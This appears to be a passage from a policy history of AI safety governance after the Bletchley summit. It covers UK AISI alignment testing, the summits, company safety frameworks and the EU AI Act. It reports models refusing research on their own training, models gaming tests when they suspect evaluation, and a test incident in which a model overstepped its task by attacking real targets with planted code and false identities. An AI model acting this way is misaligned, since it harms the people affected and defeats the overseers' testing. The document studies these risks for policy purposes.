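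The change was also narrower than the word "crisis" suggests. Within eight months Britain had committed £100 million, hired alignment researchers, founded a testing institute and persuaded China and the United States to endorse the same paragraph about control. But the government's position on legislation had not changed since March. Ritchie and colleagues record that Britain, unlike the European Union, still declined to regulate the development of frontier models.

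## Government institutes that test AI models

After the Bletchley summit, Britain had a new kind of public body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It employs machine learning researchers to test private companies' most capable models, often before their public release. Governments have long checked other products before sale, but a medicines regulator, for example, mostly reviews trials that the manufacturer has run. AISI runs its own tests, though it cannot refuse a licence as a medicines regulator can.

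### The British institute

AISI grew out of the 2023 taskforce and inherited its initial £100 million. Ministers said they would fund the institute at the taskforce's level for the rest of the decade if it could show a continuing need. Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI describes itself as the largest government team researching AI safety and security.

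In February 2024, three months after its founding, AISI reported that since October it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, hired 23 new researchers and begun testing models before release. Over its first two years, it studied more than 30 frontier systems, mainly to assess how they could contribute to cyber-attacks or to chemical and biological weapons.

The institute is legally part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no power to make a company hand over a model, and only new legislation could give it that power.

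### One round of testing

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of an alignment test by the institute. It describes tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and of three models already in use.

A round of testing begins with what the company supplies. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never sees, and internal security information. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds early safeguards and data from classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. The list does not include model weights, whose status Sunak left unclear at Bletchley. For the Opus 4.5 test, Anthropic also let the institute read the model's full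 chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The testers did not have this access for OpenAI's GPT-5, so they could see what it did but learn much less about why it did it.

The institute then decides what to measure. Most of its published work concerns capability, or what a model can do when asked. In April 2026, for instance, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated multi-step cyber-attacks. An alignment test measures what a model tends to do when it has a chance to depart from its instructions. Souly and colleagues chose to test for sabotage of safety research. AI companies increasingly use their own models as research assistants, and a model that sabotaged this work could make later models less safe without anyone noticing.

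They set up a simulated AI company and gave the model under test a job there. It might have to write training examples for another model, summarise the results of experiments, or choose a system for monitoring users' traffic. The researchers varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, which was either ordinary (better mathematics, say) or likely to provoke the model, such as making AI systems less inclined to preserve themselves;
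- the task itself;
- whether the model to be changed was another one or the very model under test;
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated the users and the output of the computer tools. It could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. Another model graded the transcripts for signs of sabotage, and people reviewed a sample of the ones it flagged.

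The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, and every flagged transcript that a person checked was a false alarm. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or with work on their own training. Refusal is a problem for a company that wants the research done, but it is a much smaller problem than sabotage because the supervisor can see it.

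The results go mainly to the government and the company. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute shared most of its findings only with them for its first two years. The institute now publishes more, including results on named models.

If the result is bad, the company decides what to do. The institute can warn ministers about a model it considers dangerous, but it cannot delay the release. Ticong reports that the institute's findings led Anthropic to change its defences. There are also signs of a wider effect. At the end of 2025, the institute's testers could still get past the safety rules of every system they had tried, but finding a general way to do so took several hours on a newer model, compared with minutes on the previous generation.

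### When a model suspects a test

Souly and colleagues did not treat their clean result as proof that the models were safe, because a model might sabotage research only where it was confident of not being caught. This possibility is harder to rule out if the model can tell a test from real work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

The researchers measured how realistic their simulation was. They took records of the institute's staff using Claude for programming, ran similar tasks through the simulation, and asked the models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time on these everyday tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests. Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so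 in 17.1%.

A year later the institute got a far higher figure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reported on several properties that help people supervise AI systems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The two tests differed, so the figures do not show how fast models' awareness of being tested is growing.

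If a model behaves perfectly in 100 independent runs, a statistician can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3% of similar situations. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96 of those runs, and that such suspicion always makes it behave well. The testers would have to discard those 96 runs. The remaining four are compatible with a misbehaviour rate as high as 53%, so the test would provide almost no information about how the model acts when it believes the situation is real.

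A model can consider that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it may behave the same way whatever it concludes. It therefore matters how often awareness of a test changes behaviour, but there is little evidence on this. Anthropic looked for signs of it in the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the company's own audit transcripts for the model. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not say whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

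One small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested could get a misleadingly good test score. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

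### An accident during testing

When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour can also be hard to interpret, as AISI discovered in July 2026. It was testing the hacking skills of several models and had deliberately given them internet access, with the companies' cyber safeguards switched off. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, Ticong reports, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented false identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person rejected the code, and investigators found no actual harm.

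In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in a closed simulation to test whether the model could be excused because it thought everyone involved was simulated. Mythos 5 did often reason that its targets were not real, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

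The institute stopped its riskiest cyber tests after the accident. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had restricted internet access, reviewed the design of its tests and begun monitoring them as they ran. It was then resuming most of the work.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws a wider conclusion from an earlier model, arguing that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control, and that more effort should go into gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling. AISI is moving in a similar direction. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the December publication, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that alignment "is not solved"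 and that this makes it more important to track what AI agents do in use. They also found that many of the properties that make such tracking possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### New names in London and Washington

Ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. They said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. People who had hoped the institute would address the harms that concern AI ethics researchers had reason to be disappointed.

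But alignment research grew under the new name. The Opus 4.5 study came after the change, and in 2026 AISI ran an expanded version of it on early versions of two more Claude models. The word "security" suits the subject because officials can treat an AI agent that acts against its instructions much like a dishonest employee with access to important systems. The institute also kept working on some social questions, and in June 2026 it published a benchmark that measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks.

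The American institute, which Gina Raimondo announced at the time of the Bletchley summit, changed more than the British one. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and it ran joint tests with the British institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation. The centre was to study "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

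CAISI still tests models before release. A briefing by the Royal Australian Air Force describes the centre's purpose as finding risks to cybersecurity and national security, which overlap with the British institute's main concerns, but the description does not include alignment. The centre seems to have changed its name again since. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) listed a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners. That name would fit the federal government's recent decision to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

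### The international network

Institutes from ten governments have belonged to a common network since 2024. AISI (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but is not a member of the network.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says that Britain became its coordinator. The new name fits the work, which is mostly about method. At San Diego the members discussed how to run automated tests well, and they have since published a document on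 best practice. Results from one country are of little use in another unless both know how the test was done, so this work is useful, but the network is far from being an international inspectorate.

The network's members also want different things from it. In February 2026 NIST said that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. Britain has meanwhile made closer arrangements with individual countries, including an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June.

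### Testing by consent

Critics of the British institute say it is too close to the companies it examines. It has recruited from them and depends on their tools and permission. In the Opus 4.5 study, the researchers adapted test software made by Anthropic and had one Anthropic model play the users in a test of another. Amba Kak's complaint about industry capture at Bletchley could also apply to the institute.

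The institute has presented its hiring from DeepMind as an achievement. The practical case for such hiring is that few people outside the companies know how to test these systems, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count it as a success that the institute attracts people with this skill despite lower pay. The institute's record is also some evidence of its independence. It has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, the company it has worked with most openly on alignment, and it has reported an accident of its own. But outsiders see only what it publishes, so they cannot know whether it softened or withheld other findings.

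The institute has no power to block a release and says it does not want to be a regulator. It wrote in October 2026 that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and preferred to help industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards. This approach has some merit, because a company may show more to a scientific partner than to an inspector who could halt a launch, and a legal duty of access might not have covered the chain of thought that Anthropic provided voluntarily. But a company can also stop cooperating when testing matters most.

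In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its testing before release, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and justified the policy by saying these were "American companies".

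The British government responded to the first reports by saying the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Access returned after 17 days, when the White House withdrew its request, according to a Telegraph story that The Straits Times carried in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI could then test Mythos 5.2 before its release, which is how it obtained the 96% figure.

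The episode was short, but it showed that the institute's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies. A British law would only partly solve that problem. Parliament could require access before a model is sold in Britain, but it could not easily overrule the US government on a model that only Americans may use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should do more work that needs no early access, such as research on verification and support for private testing firms. The institute has already made a start on this kind of work, since several other national institutes run their tests on its free software, Inspect.

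## The summits and the international scientific report after Bletchley

At Bletchley Park, governments promised to meet again and to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks. They did both, but the summits and the scientific work soon diverged. On 3 February 2026, scientists working at the governments' request published a report with a section on how people might lose control of AI systems. Sixteen days later, at a summit in New Delhi, 90 countries endorsed a declaration that did not address the subject.

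Governments have held three summits since Bletchley:

| Summit | Main text | Endorsers | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | Nothing in the Declaration; one paragraph in the Ministerial Statement |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 57 states on the first published list, plus international bodies and other organisations | Nothing |
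| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nothing |

### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all the texts that governments agreed there. In the Declaration, the leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and did not mention losing control of AI.

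Ministers from a larger group of countries met the next day and were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of such models. The word "propensity" covers what a model tends to do, which is the subject of alignment tests, as well as what it can do.

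The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

Ritchie and colleagues record that China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Seoul one. China is also missing from the ministers' list, so the clearest language on misalignment from any of the summits lacks the support of one of the two leading AI powers.

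### The companies' commitments

The most concrete result at Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed to by sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

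AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company that follows the commitments assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, during training. It decides what level of risk would be intolerable, how to keep the model below it, and what to do if its safeguards are not good enough. A company might, for example, set a threshold at a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and require strong filters on any model that reached it. If the filters failed, the company would have to hold the model back. "In the extreme", the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

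These commitments were the closest any summit came to what the pause letter had demanded in 2023. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether its models had crossed them, and nobody could penalise it for getting this wrong. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracked which companies had published frameworks. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve. Six signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

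The total was still twelve in December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Five other signatories hadn't either. Twelve out of twenty is a fair result for a promise without penalties. The scientific report's November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), adds that companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks that year, so the Seoul deadline probably prompted some of them to act.

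The frameworks cover alignment unevenly. METR's comparison shows that the companies most often planned for biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI named misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk. Eight of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a model's development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers found the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", because companies mostly described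 open research questions instead of safeguards. They also found that companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as whether to pause. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score.

Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the companies, each planning on its own to prevent disasters, also said little about how they would respond together if prevention failed, for example if a model copied itself out of its developer's systems. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in such cases.

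The promise to stop has since weakened. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, committing to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, five days after the New Delhi Declaration. Williams and Freund explain the company's two main reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The first is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful competitors could overtake it, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that a company that must pause on reaching a threshold has an incentive not to admit reaching it.

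Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. In place of the pause, it promised a public assessment of its models' overall risk every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the commitment had always been conditional, because the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. If they were right that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, the strongest of the Seoul commitments was fragile even at the company that had done most to develop the idea.

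The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. It still found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. That may be a fair complaint about Mistral's grade, but it does not explain why a document due in February 2025 was still incomplete 17 months later.

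### Paris

The French government renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to innovation and investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion European fund.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, attended the Paris summit and describes it bleakly in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He writes that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than merely given it a lower priority. Groups that wanted to present work on security threats or company frameworks hastily booked hotels around the city, and discussion of the new scientific report took place in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to the community that lost most from the change, but he also noticed that delegates heard little about the harms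 AI was already causing. So Paris did not simply replace the concerns of safety researchers with those of ethics researchers.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) supports this account. Its signatories, who included China and India, set priorities such as wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, innovation, jobs and sustainability. On safety, they praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention misalignment, the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then, or the first full edition of the international scientific report, which had appeared 13 days earlier. They did, however, endorse plans for a separate UN panel.

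JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke on the second day. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The transcript in The Spectator's *Read* includes his best-known line, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

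Vance argued that governments should concentrate on AI's opportunities and that excessive regulation could kill the industry, though he did not reject every safety concern. He also suggested that when large companies ask for safety rules, officials should check whether the rules would mainly protect those companies from competitors. Amba Kak had given much the same warning at Bletchley, but unlike Vance, she wanted better regulation rather than less.

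Neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. The American reason is less certain. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports speculation that the Trump administration objected to the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a report in The Times that American officials had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The published statement does refer to the environment and the UN, but not to existential risk. The French hosts may not have wanted to include it anyway, since delegates had heard in the opening address that they could dismiss it as science fiction.

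### New Delhi and Geneva

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its seven themes included skills, access to computing resources, science, energy efficiency and economic growth.

The theme closest to alignment in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) was "Secure and Trusted AI". Under that heading, the participants recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. The declaration is short but uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It was the first text since Bletchley that the United States, Britain and China, all leading AI countries, had all endorsed, and it required almost nothing of them. Russia and Iran also endorsed it.

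Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Swiss officials confirmed to the Indian news site ThePrint in June that the official name will be the Geneva AI Summit (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that Parmelin wants the meeting to focus on international law, and that he urged smaller countries to organise so that a few powers do not govern AI alone. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028. A summit on international law could address loss of control, but the Swiss government has not named that as the summit's purpose.

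### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned a report on the state of the science at the Bletchley summit, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Bengio's team published an interim edition just before the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February of that year. About 100 experts contributed to each of the two full editions.

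Independent researchers write the report, with administrative support from Britain's AI Security Institute. They summarise published research and make no policy recommendations. Experts nominated by about 30 governments and by international organisations comment on the drafts, as do reviewers from universities, companies and civil society, but the writers decide the final content.

Sunak's model for the report was the UN's climate panel, where government delegates approve the main summary line by line. This makes the summary harder for governments to disown later. Bengio's report does not need that approval, so his writers can work faster and report disagreements that diplomats might want to smooth over, but no government has to accept their conclusions.

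Every edition of the international scientific report has covered loss of control. The 2024 edition described it as a possible future in which society can no longer constrain some AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. It reported broad agreement that existing systems were not capable of causing this.

The 2025 edition described two conditions for losing control of AI systems. The systems would need much greater abilities to undermine human control, such as planning over long periods and evading oversight. They would also have to use those abilities, either because someone had designed them to or because training had given them unintended goals. The report also distinguished active loss of control, in which a system works against the people supervising it, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that nobody is really supervising any more. Passive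 loss of control could happen in a company or an army even if every system followed orders.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 drew on more experiments than earlier editions. It judged that AI systems were showing early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at a level that would allow one. It also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had this problem later that year when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2.

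The International AI Safety Report has consistently reported that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others think the probability is modest but the harm so severe that governments should prepare anyway. They disagree partly about how far and how fast capabilities will grow, and partly about what the experiments mean. A model that deceives its overseers in an artificial test may have a tendency that would persist in real use, or it may be reacting to an unusual situation that the researchers created.

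The United States supported the 2025 edition but declined to back the next one, whereas Britain, China and the European Union did.

### The evidence dilemma

In the 2025 edition, Bengio's team called the problem that this uncertainty creates for governments an "evidence dilemma". If officials act on limited evidence, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may have already happened or become impossible to prevent.

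Suppose a laboratory finds that a new model sometimes tries to disable its monitoring software in a simulation. A minister could require every developer to prove that its models do not do this, but might later learn that the behaviour was a quirk of one simulation. The minister could instead wait until a model did this at a real company, but by then thousands of companies might be using similar models.

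Stelling and colleagues explain why regulators may not be able to learn from accidents with advanced AI, as they have in most industries. Some of the possible harms are global or irreversible, abilities can improve faster than safeguards, and a system might conceal what it can do. But these reasons are not enough to decide when to act, because they depend on how likely the worst cases are, which the experts disagree about. The decision is also much harder for some policies than for others. A government needs little evidence to justify paying for more tests, but a great deal to justify banning a type of model.

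One way to reduce the dilemma is to decide in advance which evidence will trigger which response, as the companies promised at Seoul to do. An official who doubts that models will ever evade oversight can still agree on what should happen if a test shows that one has. This method depends on tests that models cannot recognize as tests and on companies following their own plans. Both have become harder to rely on since 2024.

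### A correction or a loss

Some governments had good reasons to welcome the broader agenda. Most countries do not develop frontier models, and many worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, who quote this remark, studied how African governments rank these concerns. They read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They coded each strategy in four ways:

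- its tone, as enthusiastic, instrumental (AI as a tool that needs managing) or cautious;
- its emphasis on development;
- its attention to safety and risk;
- the depth of its plans for carrying out and monitoring the policy.

All thirteen countries scored high on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda scored medium to high, and South Africa scored medium. The other six (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia) scored low. Only South Africa and Morocco took a cautious tone.

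Even a high score for safety seldom meant concern about alignment, because almost everything Iluobe and Selvan found on safety concerned "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and lost jobs. They distinguish these from "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power and advanced systems with goals that conflict with human welfare.

The ratings depend on the two researchers' reading of a small set of documents, and a strategy may promise more than a government can deliver. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' public statements scored low. But the emphasis on development is so uniform that a different reader would probably have found it too.

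The number of countries endorsing the main summit text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, which supports the case that the summits needed correcting. An agenda centred on frontier risk had left out what most of these governments wanted to discuss.

Iluobe and Selvan themselves draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that African governments should pay more attention to safety, especially to structural risks, and they thank participants at an effective altruism conference for inspiring some of their thinking. They say poor countries cannot put off safety, because some of the harms have already arrived and a few powerful countries are writing the rules now. They also consider the trade-off between safety and development largely artificial. That claim is easier to accept for proximate risks, which a national regulator can address, than for loss of control, which a country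 without frontier developers can do little about by itself.

Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to the new agenda because governments could already discuss development and the wider effects of AI at the United Nations, the OECD, the G20 and elsewhere, whereas Bletchley had created a forum for extreme risks from the most advanced systems. Broadening the summits gave the other subjects one more venue but left frontier safety without its own. This is a strong argument about how to divide the work among forums, and it does not depend on ranking these concerns, but he does not address how many governments had no say in the original forum's agenda.

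He proposed separate talks among the countries with the most advanced AI, and did not want campaigners to win the summits back. He thought a single meeting on extreme risk, diversity and economic growth would produce weak texts on all three. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, an opinion piece for Transformer, Whittlestone treats political interest as something that rises and falls. She advises safety advocates to look for policies that also serve other goals, such as preparing for attacks on infrastructure, and to have stricter proposals ready for when an accident or a startling new capability renews ministers' interest.

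Two specialised initiatives from the Bletchley period have survived: the network of testing institutes and the scientific report. The United States belongs to the network but does not back the latest edition of the report, which has the support of China, a country outside the network.

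## Loss of control in European and American state law

While governments at the summits collected voluntary promises, legislators in Brussels and three American states turned some of the same ideas into law. The European Union and California now impose legal duties concerning loss of control on companies that build the most capable models, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The laws share much of their vocabulary but differ in how they treat a case that alignment researchers care a great deal about, in which a model escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone.

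### From the Bletchley Declaration to the AI Act

After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament pressed to add rules on general-purpose models to the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that developers should follow codes of conduct instead. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in early December, five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

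The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

Legislators explained what they had in mind in the preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 110*. They wrote that "international approaches" had identified a need to watch for deliberate misuse and for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Those last ten words also appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had endorsed. The recital doesn't name the Declaration, but the identical wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

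The Declaration separated frontier risks from bias, privacy and human rights, but the recital lists them all together, alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and disinformation. Unlike the Declaration, the recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Neither document defines "human intent".

A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. The duties are in Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not mention control or alignment, so a company might not realise from it alone that it had to test for misalignment. The EU left that detail to a code of practice.

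### The Code of Practice

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter and was already leading the international scientific report, chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. The chapter is one of the clearest cases of alignment researchers writing the details of a legal regime.

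*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyber-attacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The code cites recital 110 and its "international approaches" as grounds for the list. The Bletchley phrase thus passed from a diplomatic text into a preamble, and then into instructions for companies.

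The instructions cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Developers must consider tendencies such as misalignment with human intent or values, a readiness to deceive or manipulate, disregard for the law, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. The list also includes discriminatory bias and making things up, which are familiar concerns in AI ethics.

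The definition of deception also covers cases where a model detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and deliberately performs below its ability. When companies test a model, they must consider how far its behaviour in the test predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

Before selling a new model in the EU, a signatory goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for each, such as a coding agent that disables its monitoring software and copies itself to an outside server.
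2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, modelling how the harm could come about, and estimating how probable and how severe it would be.
3. It compares the result with limits that it set in advance, leaving a margin for error in case the tests missed something.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts again, and it may not release the model in the meantime.

Each company sets its own limits and must justify them. The limits must refer to the model's capabilities, but Samwald and colleagues let the company decide whether they also refer to the model's tendencies. Requiring limits to refer to capabilities is a sensible precaution while models can recognise tests, since a company can't excuse a dangerous ability by pointing to good behaviour. But because referring to tendencies is optional, a company need not set any limit on misaligned behaviour itself.

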